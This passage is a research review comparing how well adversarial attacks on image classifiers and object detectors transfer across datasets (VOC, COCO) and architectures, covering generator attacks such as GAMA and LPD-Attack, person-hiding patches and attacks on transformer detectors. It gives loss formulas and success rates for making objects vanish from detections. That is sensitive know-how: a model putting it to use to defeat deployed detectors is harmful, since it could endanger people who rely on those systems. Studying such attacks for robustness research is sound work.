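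Inkawhich and colleagues also attacked classifiers trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, using surrogates trained on ImageNet. Eight of the twenty category pairs were shared by both datasets, such as barn or volcano, and the other twelve were only related. Averaged over the published results, the feature attack produced the intended label 43.7% of the time for shared categories and 26.4% for related ones. It caused an error of any kind 88.8% of the time for shared categories and 83.7% for related ones. Targeted success was therefore 17 points lower for related categories, while the overall error rate was only 5 points lower. The comparison is rough because the pairs also differ in other ways. For example, using mountain tent as a proxy for campsite succeeded 59.5% of the time, while the shared category barn succeeded only 20.9% of the time.

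### Attacks that only make objects vanish

An attacker who only wants objects to disappear doesn't need the detectors to share labels, because any detector can return no detections. In *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, TOG's vanishing attack uses only the objectness part of the loss, so it involves no categories.

*On Feasibility of Intent Obfuscating Attacks* (2024) argues that turning an object into background should be easier than turning it into another category, because background includes everything that COCO doesn't label. VOC labels fewer kinds of object, so its background is broader.

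Targeted attacks that fail often still cause detection errors. In one example from the zero-query paper, the attacker tried to make a horse register as a cat, but the victim model detected a sheep. In another, the attacker tried to make a sofa register as a bicycle, but the sofa went undetected. Both errors would lower the detector's mAP, even though neither was the one the attacker wanted. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* likewise reports that transferred perturbations can affect different models in different ways.

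The main objection to the context view is that it may explain only targeted success. Most of the evidence for transfer between detectors measures lost mAP, which any kind of error can cause. Nakka and Salzmann's attack, for example, still worked on VOC detectors when its generators were trained on comics, which have no realistic scenes to learn context from.

The evidence on whether untargeted attacks transfer better is mixed. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (2023) reports that DAG transfers somewhat better than the paper's own attack for hiding objects, and attributes this to DAG being untargeted. *ShapeShifter* (2018) found the opposite when it tested perturbed stop signs on eight other COCO-trained detectors. The untargeted perturbation transferred worst, and one designed to get the sign detected as a person transferred best. Every perturbation counted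 as successful if it stopped the detector from reporting a stop sign.

Context might also contribute to vanishing. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) moved objects from COCO photographs onto new natural backgrounds and tested five detectors. The number of missed objects rose by 90–227%, while false detections fell by 33–61%. The detectors mostly missed objects instead of mislabelling them, so a perturbation that disrupts an object's surroundings might make a detector miss the object without targeting any label.

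However, the experiment replaced whole backgrounds, a far larger change than a faint perturbation makes. In a separate test on a wider set of images, Zlotnikov and colleagues used plain coloured backgrounds, and missed objects rose by only 13% on average. Detectors can evidently find most objects without a scene around them. Differences between VOC's scenes and COCO's are therefore unlikely to protect a detector from a vanishing attack, especially since the shared categories appear alongside similar objects in both datasets.

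## What a change of dataset costs an attack

Two 2022 studies by Aich and colleagues, one introducing GAMA and the other LPD-Attack, trained perturbation generators on VOC and on COCO and tested both versions on the same victim models. This comparison is needed to calculate how much less effective an attack becomes when the dataset changes. Both studies also retrained the older generator attacks GAP, CDA and TAP on each dataset, and the GAMA study added BIA. All the surrogates were multi-label classifiers, and the perturbation budget was 10.

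### Two attacks for pictures with several objects

The older attacks were mostly trained on ImageNet photographs, which usually have one main object. GAMA and LPD-Attack are both designed to use scenes with several.

GAMA does this with CLIP, a pair of networks trained on about 400 million images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of 512 numbers, and the other does the same for text. An image and a matching caption get similar lists.

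Before training the generator, the attacker writes a prompt such as "a photo depicts cat and dog" for every pair of categories that appear together in at least one training image, and encodes the prompts with CLIP. Then, for each training image, the attacker draws some prompts at random and keeps the one whose CLIP embedding is least similar to the image's. For a picture of a sofa and a bottle, this might be the prompt about a car and a bicycle.

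The generator learns by minimising the sum of three losses. Here z is the list of features that a middle layer of the surrogate produces for the clean image, z′ is the list for the perturbed image, v is CLIP's encoding of the clean image, and t is its encoding of the chosen prompt:

surrogate loss = cosine similarity of z and z′

image loss = −‖v − z′‖² ÷ 512

text loss = [‖z′ − t‖² + max(0, 1 − ‖z′ − z‖)] ÷ 512

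The surrogate loss is the one BIA uses. The image loss pushes the perturbed features away from CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The text loss pulls them toward the unsuitable prompt and adds a penalty when they are less than 1 away from the clean features.

It is unclear how much the text prompts contribute to this attack. The surrogate's 512 features and CLIP's 512 numbers come from separately trained networks, so matching positions in the two lists have no particular relation. Pulling the features toward a prompt might work mainly because it gives the generator a fixed direction to push in. The choice of CLIP model also made a large difference. GAMA reduced the average score of VOC classifiers to 33% with the CLIP model used in the main tests, but only to 50%, hardly better than TAP, with a similar model that divides images into larger squares.

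LPD-Attack needs no outside model. It compares the surrogate's features at individual locations, which Aich and colleagues call patches. In a street scene, the features at a person's head differ from those at a bicycle's tyre. The attacker takes the perturbed features at one location, q, and compares them with the clean features at the same location, c₀, and at 128 other locations, c₁ to c₁₂₈:

loss = −log [ exp(q·c₀ ÷ 0.07) ÷ Σᵣ exp(q·cᵣ ÷ 0.07) ]

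The sum runs over all 129 locations. If the perturbed head still looks most like the clean head, the fraction is close to 1 and the loss is close to 0. If it looks equally like every location, the fraction is 1/129 and the loss is 4.9. The generator maximises this loss, so it learns to make each part of the picture look like some other part. A second term is the squared distance between clean and perturbed features, as in TAP, but over several layers.

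### The cost for COCO detectors

The GAMA study is more useful for detectors. Aich and colleagues used the generators to perturb COCO photographs, then fed the results to four COCO-trained detectors: Faster R-CNN, RetinaNet, DETR and Deformable DETR. Neither version of an attack had access to a detector, so both versions were black-box. The table gives the detectors' average mAP (%) at an overlap threshold of 0.5. On clean images, the average was 59.4%.

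| Surrogate | Attack | Trained on VOC | Trained on COCO | Cost of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | GAP | 38.0 | 13.4 | +24.6 |
| ResNet-152 | TAP | 34.6 | 13.2 | +21.4 |
| ResNet-152 | BIA | 26.4 | 12.9 | +13.5 |
| ResNet-152 | GAMA | 12.1 | 11.7 | +0.4 |
| ResNet-152 | CDA | 27.9 | 28.3 | −0.4 |
| VGG19 | TAP | 32.9 | 11.3 | +21.6 |
| VGG19 | GAP | 39.9 | 31.1 | +8.8 |
| VGG19 | BIA | 29.9 | 22.3 | +7.6 |
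| VGG19 | GAMA | 17.0 | 18.7 | −1.7 |
| VGG19 | CDA | 24.4 | 32.7 | −8.3 |

Changing the dataset weakens some attacks by as much as about 25 points and strengthens others. With the ResNet-152 surrogate, TAP removed 78% of the detectors' mAP when trained on COCO but 42% when trained on VOC, so it lost nearly half its effect. GAMA removed 80% with either training set.

The published results probably contain a mistake in the row for CDA with VGG19, which shows the attack becoming much stronger after the change of dataset. Its scores on the four detectors after COCO training are 37.0, 34.7, 31.2 and 28.2. The last three are also GAP's scores on the first three detectors, in the same order, which suggests a copying error. Without that row, no attack gains more than 1.7 points from the change, which is small enough to be chance.

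Every attack trained on VOC still did considerable damage. The weakest, GAP with VGG19, removed 33% of the detectors' mAP, although shrinking the images may account for some of that loss.

Aich and colleagues also trained generators on COCO with a third surrogate, DenseNet-169. The GAMA generator reduced the detectors to 5.6% mAP, the lowest score in the study. They give no matching result for VOC, so it is unknown how much a change of dataset would weaken this attack. Their tests on classifiers suggest that the loss would be large.

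### Swapping the datasets in both directions

The detector results cover only one direction, from VOC to COCO. For multi-label classifiers, Aich and colleagues tested both directions, using six networks trained on VOC and the same six trained on COCO. They measured accuracy with the Hamming score, which is the number of correctly predicted categories divided by the number of categories that are predicted, present in the picture, or both. If a picture contains a dog and a person and the classifier predicts a dog and a cat, the score is 1/3.

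The table gives average scores (%) for three of the attacks. On clean images, the VOC classifiers scored 82.7% and the COCO classifiers 66.6%.

| Attack and surrogate | VOC victims, VOC-trained attack | VOC victims, COCO-trained attack | Cost | COCO victims, COCO-trained attack | COCO victims, VOC-trained attack | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, VGG19 | 51.84 | 33.93 | −17.9 | 17.68 | 32.57 | +14.9 |
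| TAP, ResNet-152 | 59.56 | 45.60 | −14.0 | 28.74 | 39.22 | +10.5 |
| CDA, VGG19 | 51.12 | 46.78 | −4.3 | 28.34 | 35.86 | +7.5 |
| CDA, ResNet-152 | 52.81 | 62.31 | +9.5 | 41.68 | 39.81 | −1.9 |
| GAMA, VGG19 | 32.74 | 36.17 | +3.4 | 18.54 | 16.35 | −2.2 |
| GAMA, ResNet-152 | 37.49 | 39.30 | +1.8 | 27.42 | 27.89 | +0.5 |
| GAMA, DenseNet-169 | 49.19 | 23.25 | −25.9 | 14.26 | 30.49 | +16.2 |

The simplest reading of TAP's results is that its COCO-trained generator was stronger than its VOC-trained one. It did more damage to both COCO and VOC classifiers, so an attacker targeting a VOC classifier would have done better to train TAP on COCO.

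Averaging the effect of a change of dataset over both directions separates a generator's strength from any penalty for attacking an unfamiliar dataset. If COCO simply produces stronger generators, the change weakens attacks more for COCO victims and less for VOC victims, by similar amounts, so the average cancels this difference. For TAP with VGG19, the change weakens the attack by 22% of the clean score for COCO victims and strengthens it by 22% for VOC victims, so the average effect is close to zero.

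The same calculation for all seven rows gives averages between −3.5% and +4.3% of the clean score, with a mean of about 0.8%. So there is little sign that a mismatch between VOC and COCO weakens these attacks by itself. This assumes that a stronger generator's advantage relative to the clean score is about the same on both kinds of victim, which is only roughly true.

Each average for attacks trained on the victim's own dataset includes one white-box case, because the surrogate is among the six victims. This exaggerates how much a change of dataset weakens an attack. Leaving out the victim with the surrogate's architecture from both averages changes GAMA's six drops in effectiveness by at most 1.5 points, so the pattern stays the same.

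Aich and colleagues trained GAMA on VOC five times with VGG19 as the surrogate, and the average score of the VOC classifiers ranged from 31.1% to 33.9%. When an attack weakens by only 2 or 3 points after a change of dataset, the difference could therefore come from the random start of training.

GAMA's result with DenseNet-169 is too large to dismiss in this way, but it may be weak evidence about the datasets. The generator trained on VOC left its own surrogate with a score of 45.0%, even though it had learned to fool that network. The generator trained on COCO left the same VOC network with 26.3% without using it in training. The VOC generators for VGG19 and ResNet-152 left their own surrogates with only 5.9% and 20.5%. The DenseNet generator evidently learned a poor attack from VOC, and the study reports repeated training runs only for VGG19. Training the DenseNet generator again from several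 random starts would show whether VOC was the cause.

### LPD-Attack and a disputed baseline

LPD-Attack's results suggest that changing the dataset weakens an attack much less. Aich and colleagues test attacks on a different classifier trained on the same dataset (Setting 2) and on a classifier trained on the other dataset (Setting 3). ResNet-152, VGG19 and DenseNet-169 classifiers served as both victims and surrogates.

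The published averages for Setting 3 include victims with the surrogate's architecture, but those for Setting 2 do not, so the two are not quite comparable. The table excludes these victims from both, which raises LPD-Attack's Setting 3 scores from 52.06% to 52.48% on VOC and from 38.69% to 39.28% on COCO. Clean scores averaged 83.3% on VOC and 67.3% on COCO.

| Attack | VOC victims, VOC-trained attack (Setting 2) | VOC victims, COCO-trained attack (Setting 3) | Cost | COCO victims, COCO-trained attack (Setting 2) | COCO victims, VOC-trained attack (Setting 3) | Cost |
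|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAP | 56.24 | 56.06 | −0.2 | 41.05 | 41.27 | +0.2 |
| CDA | 55.86 | 55.96 | +0.1 | 41.17 | 40.81 | −0.4 |
| TAP | 55.32 | 52.59 | −2.7 | 37.08 | 40.38 | +3.3 |
| LPD-Attack | 54.37 | 52.48 | −1.9 | 36.97 | 39.28 | +2.3 |

TAP and LPD-Attack again did better after training on COCO, whichever dataset the victim was trained on. But the scores are suspiciously similar. GAP generators trained on VOC with three different surrogates left the COCO version of ResNet-152 with 44.9%, 45.0% and 44.9%. A GAP generator trained on that network itself also left it with 45.0%, although white-box access usually makes a large difference.

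The study's ImageNet results make this stranger. The GAP generator trained on VOC with ResNet-152 lowered the average accuracy of six ImageNet classifiers by less than 1 point, yet it lowered the scores of COCO classifiers by more than 20, which is hard to explain. Something other than the perturbation may have lowered the attacked scores, such as a difference in how the researchers prepared clean and attacked images. If so, the real effects are much smaller than they look, and a loss of 2 or 3 points from changing datasets could be a large part of them. COCO classifiers scored only 4 points lower under LPD-Attack trained on COCO than under GAP.

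The two studies also report different results for GAP. In both, the ImageNet version of VGG16 had a clean accuracy of 70.15%. After an attack by a GAP generator trained on VOC with ResNet-152, its accuracy was 69.19% in the LPD-Attack study and 34.04% in the GAMA study. The attack, surrogate, training photographs and budget were nominally the same, and the two teams shared several members.

The known differences in training don't explain this. The GAMA study trained its generators for 10 passes through VOC and the LPD-Attack study for 20, which should have made GAP stronger there, but it was almost harmless. TAP and CDA show similar gaps between the studies. With the same surrogate, TAP trained on VOC left the six ImageNet classifiers with an average accuracy of 69.9% in one study and 43.6% in the other.

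The two studies disagree by 35 points about one baseline, which is more than any attack in the tables above lost from a change of dataset. Scores from one study therefore can't be compared with scores from the other, and the claim that either new attack beats the older ones depends on which baseline is right. The GAMA study's results are more believable because its attacks generally did the most damage to networks similar to their surrogates, as in most other work on transfer. Its results should also be treated with some caution because of the likely copying error.

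### Why training on COCO often gives a stronger attack

ImageNet is a neutral test of the generators because none of them were trained on it. In the GAMA study, GAP, TAP and BIA generators trained on COCO lowered the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers by 5 to 20 points more than those trained on VOC, whichever surrogate was used. CDA's results were mixed. GAMA did about equally well with either training set when the surrogate was VGG19 or ResNet-152, but much better with COCO when it was DenseNet-169.

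The LPD-Attack study seems to confirm COCO's advantage, but the difference it reports could come from the surrogate models. In its summary, ImageNet classifiers average 45.1% accuracy after LPD-Attack trained on VOC and 27.5% after LPD-Attack trained on COCO. The captions describe these as averages over three surrogates, but the VOC figure matches the result for ResNet-152 alone, and the COCO figure matches the result for DenseNet-169 alone.

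COCO's advantage could come from its size, variety or busier scenes. The two datasets differ in all three, and neither study varied them separately.

Dataset size is the simplest explanation. *SwitchPatch* (2025) puts COCO's 2017 training set at about 118,000 photographs, whereas the pooled VOC set has 16,551. In the GAMA study, the generators trained for ten passes over VOC or five over COCO, so the COCO generators processed about 3.6 times as many images. Training took about an hour on VOC and ten hours on COCO. Part of VOC's apparent disadvantage may therefore come from stopping training early. Longer training on VOC would test this, although it would repeat the same photographs rather than add new ones.

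Work on image classifiers gives some support for the role of variety. In *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) collected their own photographs from Flickr and Google and trained surrogates to recognise 2, 14 or 25 categories. They then trained generators like GAP's against groups of these surrogates and used the generators to attack ImageNet classifiers.

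With a group of three surrogates, the victims' accuracy fell by 34 points when the surrogates recognized 2 categories, 40 points when they recognized 14, and 54 points when they recognized 25. The generators were always trained on photographs of the same six categories, so the attack's improvement must have come from the surrogates. COCO's 80 categories could help an attacker in the same way.

The effect was less consistent with four surrogates. Going from 14 to 25 categories raised the loss from 55 to 57 points in one group and lowered it from 61 to 58 in another. Each category came with about 1,000 training photographs, so surrogates trained on more categories were also trained on more photographs. Like a comparison of VOC and COCO, the experiment therefore can't separate the effect of category variety from that of training set size.

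Jalwana and colleagues also give a rough independent estimate of how much a change of dataset weakens an attack. When they replaced the 25-category surrogates with ImageNet classifiers, which shared the victims' training photographs and all 1,000 categories, the victims lost another 4 to 14 points. That difference is similar to many in the GAMA study, but it again combines the effects of different photographs and far more categories.

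There is less reason to think that COCO's busier scenes are responsible. If they were, attacks designed for pictures with several objects should benefit most from COCO, but in both studies TAP usually gained more than the new attack. This isn't conclusive, because an attack that already performs well with VOC has less room to improve. But Nakka and Salzmann's generators severely degraded VOC-trained detectors after learning from ImageNet's mostly simple scenes, so a generator evidently doesn't need crowded pictures to learn a strong attack.

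Luck may also affect which pattern a generator learns. Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, examined a TAP generator trained on ImageNet and found that it added nearly the same circular texture to every picture. It hardly changed 424 of the 512 channels at the layer it was meant to disrupt. They then trained separate generators to disrupt one channel each. The generator they ranked first fooled 16 convolutional ImageNet classifiers 84.0% of the time on average, compared with 71.5% for TAP.

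So the texture a generator learns has a large effect on how well its perturbations transfer. If training on VOC tends to lead TAP to a less harmful texture, its perturbations would be weaker against every victim, as the GAMA study found. This would also help explain GAMA's failure with DenseNet-169. Nakka and Alahi did not train on VOC or COCO, so this explanation remains a guess.

A few more training runs could separate these explanations. Training the generator and surrogate on 16,551 random COCO photographs would remove the difference in dataset size. Choosing only photographs with one or two of VOC's twenty categories would then remove most of the differences in variety and crowding. If COCO still gave better results, the cause would have to be something else about its photographs.

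### The victims and attacks still to test

Neither study attacks a VOC-trained detector or uses any detector as a surrogate. The detector results therefore show how attacks built with a VOC classifier affect a COCO detector, but not whether a perturbation learned on a COCO detector would transfer to a VOC detector. Judging by the classifier results, a generator trained on COCO would probably do at least as well against a VOC detector as one trained on VOC, but detectors also have to locate objects, and VOC detectors treat sixty of COCO's categories as background.

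This gap may exist partly because few ready-made VOC models are available. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025), which tests how well published detectors withstand attacks and image damage, found only two detection methods trained on VOC. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which presents a defence for multi-label classifiers, had a similar problem and made its VOC classifier by fine-tuning one trained on COCO. This was reasonable for testing a defence, but a model already trained on COCO would be a poor victim for testing transfer between the two datasets.

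Recent work on generator attacks has mostly moved to other datasets. Nakka and Alahi tested their attack on image datasets of birds, cars and aircraft. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) used the same three kinds of image, along with CIFAR, SVHN and STL-10. In *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to improve transfer by keeping the generator's early features stable during training. This could matter if the pattern a generator learns depends partly on chance.

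The closest successor to GAMA is the attack in *Generative attack in complex real-world scenarios* (2026). The paper criticises existing attacks that use CLIP's text encoder because they choose prompts at random and allow only two categories per scene, as GAMA does. Its attack chooses prompts by clustering, so that they can describe fuller scenes, and gives the generator easier images before harder ones. The paper reports better results than earlier attacks within one domain, across domains and across tasks, but these comparisons don't measure how much less effective the attack becomes when the dataset changes.

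## Whether a new architecture is a bigger obstacle than a new dataset

A mismatch between VOC and COCO seems to do little by itself to weaken an attack, judging by the generator attacks of Aich and colleagues. A mismatch in architecture may weaken it more. DAG perturbations still removed about half of a ZFNet detector's mAP when only its training photographs differed from the source detector's, but at most 8% when the backbone differed. However, DAG stops early, so stronger attacks give a fairer comparison.

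### Patches across detectors

Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, varied the detector, the object category and the dataset in one study. They mostly used adversarial patches that hide people, each trained on 10,000 COCO photographs. At every step, the surrogate finds the people in a photograph, and the attacker pastes a copy of the patch over each of them, with random changes to its angle, position, brightness and contrast. The attacker then updates the patch to reduce this loss:

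loss = sum over candidate boxes of max(s + 1, 0)²

Here s is a box's objectness score or, in a one-stage detector, its score for "person". A score above 0 means the detector treats the box as containing an object. A box scoring 2 adds 9 to the loss, one scoring −0.5 adds 0.25, and one scoring below −1 adds nothing, so boxes that the detector has already rejected by that margin don't influence the attack. The loss has to cover all the boxes because hundreds of them can overlap one person. If the attack suppresses only the highest-scoring box, non-maximum suppression keeps the next highest.

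The detectors were YOLOv2, YOLOv3 and two versions of Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. The C4 version proposes regions from features at one resolution, and the FPN version uses several. Wu and colleagues downloaded one copy of each detector and trained another from scratch. A patch learned on the downloaded YOLOv2 can therefore be given a black-box test on the retrained YOLOv2, which has different weights but the same architecture. The table gives the relative drop (%) in the retrained copies' average precision for people, calculated from the published scores.

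| Patch learned on | Faster R-CNN C4 | Faster R-CNN FPN | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN C4 | 68.9 | 61.8 | 32.1 | 35.2 |
| Faster R-CNN FPN | 73.2 | 76.1 | 79.4 | 45.9 |
| YOLOv2 | 75.9 | 73.9 | 88.0 | 65.5 |
| YOLOv3 | 63.3 | 66.9 | 74.6 | 51.5 |
| None (plain grey patch) | 37.0 | 38.1 | 24.9 | 22.8 |

Patches removed 71% of the average precision when the architecture matched and 62% when it didn't. A plain grey patch removed 31% just by covering part of the person, so changing the architecture reduced the damage done by the pattern itself by about a fifth. More than half of that reduction comes from a single pairing, the C4 patch against YOLOv2.

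The choice of surrogate mattered more than whether its architecture matched the victim's. The YOLOv2 patch degraded YOLOv3 and the C4 detector more than patches trained on those architectures did. Similarly, in the generator results, an attack trained on COCO was often stronger against VOC classifiers than one trained on VOC.

*Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) found drops of a similar size for patches against three detectors that combine visible and infrared images. Replacing a detector's own patch with one learned on another detector lowered the success rate by 0.3 to 10.4 percentage points. All three detectors were tested on the same dataset, DroneVehicle.

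### Patches across categories and datasets

Wu and colleagues also trained patches to hide horses and buses, and tested each one on all twenty VOC categories. The table shows average precision (%), with the twenty-category averages calculated from the published scores.

| Patch | Average over 20 categories | Relative drop | Patch's own category | Grey patch on that category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
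| None (clean images) | 75.4 | – | – | – |
| Grey | 18.0 | 76.2% | – | – |
| Horse | 15.9 | 78.9% | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Bus | 14.5 | 80.7% | 18.4 | 26.9 |
| Person | 5.3 | 93.0% | 5.5 | 35.8 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that a patch trained to suppress one category suppresses many others. The evidence is convincing for the person patch, which was more effective than the plain grey patch in every category. They suggest that it transfers well because people appear alongside most other objects. But the horse and bus patches did little more than cover part of the object, and the horse patch was less effective than the grey patch at suppressing horse detections.

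Wu and colleagues used pictures from the INRIA pedestrian dataset to test patches learned on COCO detectors against detectors trained on VOC, a test that the generator studies lack. The patches greatly reduced average precision for people, and the VOC-trained detectors held up less well than COCO-trained ones on the same pictures, so training on VOC gave no visible protection from a COCO patch. The study shows these results only in a chart and doesn't include a patch trained on VOC, so we can't calculate how much the dataset change affected the attack.

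In a test with printed posters, a patch trained on INRIA instead of COCO worked well against its surrogate, YOLOv2, but transferred less well to other detectors. This suggests that the effects of dataset and architecture can interact. A narrow training set may weaken an attack only slightly unless the target's architecture also differs from the surrogate's.

### Why a patch may transfer more easily

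Part of a patch's effect doesn't depend on transfer, because covering someone's torso removes information that any detector would use, whatever its architecture or training data. A perturbation with a budget of 10 leaves the torso visible, so it has to exploit something the surrogate and victim share.

A patch can also use large, high-contrast shapes, and the attacker trains it to work even when rotated or resized. It should therefore depend less on how a particular detector preprocesses images.

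The pattern still matters. A crop from a Seurat painting that looked much like the YOLOv2 patch was not consistently better than plain grey, and the YOLOv2 patch worked poorly when Wu and colleagues held it upside down. *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Luo and Yuan, 2026) isolates the pattern's effect by counting a patch as successful only on pictures where the detector still finds the person behind a grey patch of the same size.

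### Transformer detectors

The main recent evidence on faint perturbations comes from *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* by Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026). They ran several attacks on the same seven detectors and concluded that modern attacks transfer poorly to transformer-based ones. All the detectors were trained on COCO and all the images came from the VOC 2007 test set, so the test uses new images and varies mainly the architecture.

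The table gives relative drops in mAP (%) for the five detectors that these attacks never used as surrogates. CAA is the context-aware attack by Cai and colleagues. EBAD also tries to change labels, and it adjusts how much each of several surrogates contributes. OSFD is the feature attack by Ding and colleagues. DINO is a later relative of DETR. Swin is a family of transformer backbones that includes the small Swin-T and the large Swin-L.

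| Victim | Backbone | CAA | EBAD, tuned on YOLOv3 | OSFD from YOLOv3 | OSFD from Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 41.2 | 39.0 | 92.6 | 96.7 |
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 54.7 | 53.9 | 89.5 | 93.4 |
| YOLOX | CSPNet | 10.6 | 12.1 | 84.3 | 70.2 |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin-T | 15.8 | 17.1 | 85.5 | 77.6 |
| DINO | Swin-L | 3.8 | 4.5 | 27.3 | 15.4 |

These results support a narrower conclusion than the one Winter and colleagues draw. The transformer detector DETR lost more than the convolutional FCOS to both label attacks, and the convolutional YOLOX resisted those attacks slightly better than Mask R-CNN with its transformer backbone. OSFD broke every detector except DINO.

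The type of attack therefore explains most of the difference for four of the five victims. Mask R-CNN lost about 16% of its mAP to CAA and about 80% to OSFD, even though OSFD changed pixel values by at most 7 while CAA and EBAD used a limit of 30. That limit isn't equivalent in the two attacks, since it applies to each step in CAA and to the total change in EBAD. GAMA fits this pattern, since it also targets features and badly damaged a group of detectors that included DETR.

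DINO's robustness is harder to explain by attack type. DINO differs from the Mask R-CNN model in detection method and backbone size, and it had the highest clean score, so we can't tell from the benchmark which of these protected it. When the surrogate was Mask R-CNN with Swin-T, OSFD removed 40.2% of DINO's mAP, more than with either convolutional surrogate. A backbone from the same family evidently helps the attack, but DINO still kept most of its accuracy. The GAMA study didn't include DINO, so it is unclear whether a generator would do better.

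An attack can also transfer poorly between detectors with the same architecture. Winter and colleagues found that TOG reduced mAP by 98% on its own version of YOLOv3, but by only 22% on another implementation. If TOG's version was the one that Chow and colleagues trained on VOC, the change of dataset may explain part of the difference.

### White-box attacks on transformers

Transformer detectors might resist transferred attacks because they are hard to fool in general. Yahn, Tekin and colleagues, in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, show that they are not. Their attack, AFOG, learns a perturbation together with a map that strengthens or weakens it at each pixel:

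attacked image = clean image + map × perturbation

The map starts at 1 everywhere. In each of ten steps, the attacker uses the gradient to update both parts, then clips the result to a budget of 8. The map usually concentrates on the main objects first and spreads to their surroundings later. Learning the map improved the attack by 15% on average across twelve transformer detectors.

With white-box access, AFOG reduced DETR's mAP on COCO from 42.1% to 4.1% and a Swin-L detector's from 56.8% to 7.3%. The version that makes objects vanish reduced mAP to 5.1% or less on all twelve detectors, including one with more than a billion parameters. These detectors are as fragile as older ones when the attacker has their weights, so DINO probably resisted the attacks in the benchmark because the perturbations failed to transfer.

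Yahn and colleagues collected published results for five attacks computed on Faster R-CNN with a perturbation budget of 16, but didn't test whether AFOG transfers. The five attacks left DETR with 12.7% to 28.6% mAP and a Swin detector with 42.3% to 50.7%. If the clean scores were close to those in the AFOG experiments, DETR lost between a third and two-thirds of its mAP and Swin lost at most a quarter.

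AFOG's effectiveness depends heavily on how the image is prepared. In a white-box test on VOC images, Winter and colleagues found that DETR scored 13.2% mAP when the attacked images were kept at the size used to compute the perturbation, and 66.6% after they restored the images to their original size. DETR scored 80.3% on clean images. In a transfer test, a researcher could easily mistake this weakening of the attack for an effect of the victim's architecture or training data.

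### The backbone matters more than the rest of the detector

DETR and the Swin detectors both use transformers, but in different places. DETR normally extracts features with a convolutional ResNet and uses a transformer to turn them into boxes. A Swin detector uses a transformer to extract the features. Attacks computed on a ResNet surrogate should therefore transfer better to DETR than to a Swin detector.

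*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* tests this well because it changes the backbone and the detection method separately. All its models were fine-tuned on the same detection dataset, BDD100k, which contains driving scenes. The attack was projected gradient descent with 40 steps and a budget of 16. The table gives the relative drop in mAP, calculated from the published scores, for two surrogates with ResNet-50 backbones.

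| Change from surrogate to victim | Surrogate: Faster R-CNN | Surrogate: RetinaNet |
|---|---|---|
| Other detection method, same backbone | 92% | 99% |
| Segmentation with Mask R-CNN, same backbone | 92% | 97% |
| Same method, deeper ResNet-101 backbone | 75% | 91% |
| Same method, transformer backbone | 47% (Swin-T) | 75% (PVT) |

Changing from Faster R-CNN to RetinaNet, or the reverse, hardly protected the victim. Keeping the detection algorithm but switching to a transformer backbone protected it much more. This contradicts the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, which treats a new detection algorithm as a harder test than a new backbone. As with OSFD, attacks may transfer better between detectors with the same backbone partly because they share pretraining.

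On the same scale, the attacks in the GAMA study lost between 0 and 41 percentage points when trained on VOC instead of COCO, and much of that loss probably came from weaker generators. Here, with no change of dataset, attacks lost 24 to 46 points more against a transformer backbone than against a new detection method. The comparison is rough because the attacks differ, but a new backbone family looks like a bigger obstacle than a move between VOC and COCO, while a new detection method on a familiar backbone looks like a smaller one.

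Perturbations that Pham and colleagues computed on YOLOv8x removed about 74% of Swin-T's mAP, so a transformer backbone gives only partial protection. Nguyen and colleagues found that sharing a backbone didn't always help perturbations transfer. When they used EBAD with a budget of 10 on 500 COCO images, perturbations computed on Faster R-CNN removed 19% of RetinaNet's mAP but only 7% of DETR's, although all three detectors had ResNet-50 backbones. However, EBAD removed only 8% of DETR's mAP even with DETR as its own surrogate, so the attack may have been too weak to show a benefit from sharing a backbone.

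### Simple and crowded pictures

The attacked images could also matter, regardless of the victim model's architecture. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* introduces TriPatch, a patch attack that simultaneously lowers confidence, shifts boxes and disrupts non-maximum suppression. Its patches work better on INRIA than on COCO, which the paper attributes to INRIA's simpler scenes.

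In the published scores, COCO's fuller scenes don't appear to protect a detector, so there is no protective effect for scene complexity to explain. When the same detector was both surrogate and victim, mAP under attack was lower on COCO than on INRIA for all eight detectors. YOLOv3 fell to 1.3% on COCO and 12.0% on INRIA, and Faster R-CNN fell to 8.3% and 28.4%. The attack did more damage on COCO in 55 of the 64 detector pairings. The paper sets the clean score to 100% on both datasets, so a difference in starting scores can't explain this.

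Liang and colleagues found a similar difference between COCO and VOC. For each of eleven models, they trained one white-box patch on a mixture of 622 pictures from COCO, 539 from VOC and 163 from a third dataset, all showing exactly one person. The table gives success rates (%) for the six detectors on separate test pictures, counting only people whom the detector could find behind a grey patch. The last column is for street scenes from the Waymo driving dataset, which the attacker didn't train on.

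| Detector | COCO pictures | VOC pictures | Waymo pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 80.3 | 66.7 | 86.1 |
| YOLO26s | 66.1 | 50.5 | 38.7 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 63.0 | 53.8 | 80.4 |
| YOLO-World | 25.6 | 15.0 | 25.3 |
| Grounding DINO, Tiny | 64.2 | 56.1 | 62.1 |
| Grounding DINO, Base | 60.0 | 47.7 | 40.2 |

Every detector was easier to fool on COCO pictures, by 8 to 16 points, even though the patch and the weights were the same. Crowding is an unlikely cause, because each picture had only one person. On Waymo, success rose for three detectors and fell for three, compared with each detector's average over the three training datasets. Unfamiliar pictures therefore don't reliably make a patch less effective, at least when the attacker has the victim's weights.

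The third dataset, AdvT-Shirt-1K, shows people wearing shirts printed with patches that other researchers designed to fool older detectors. All eleven models found at least 95% of these people. This result suggests that patches can lose their effect as detectors change, although printing may have weakened the patterns.

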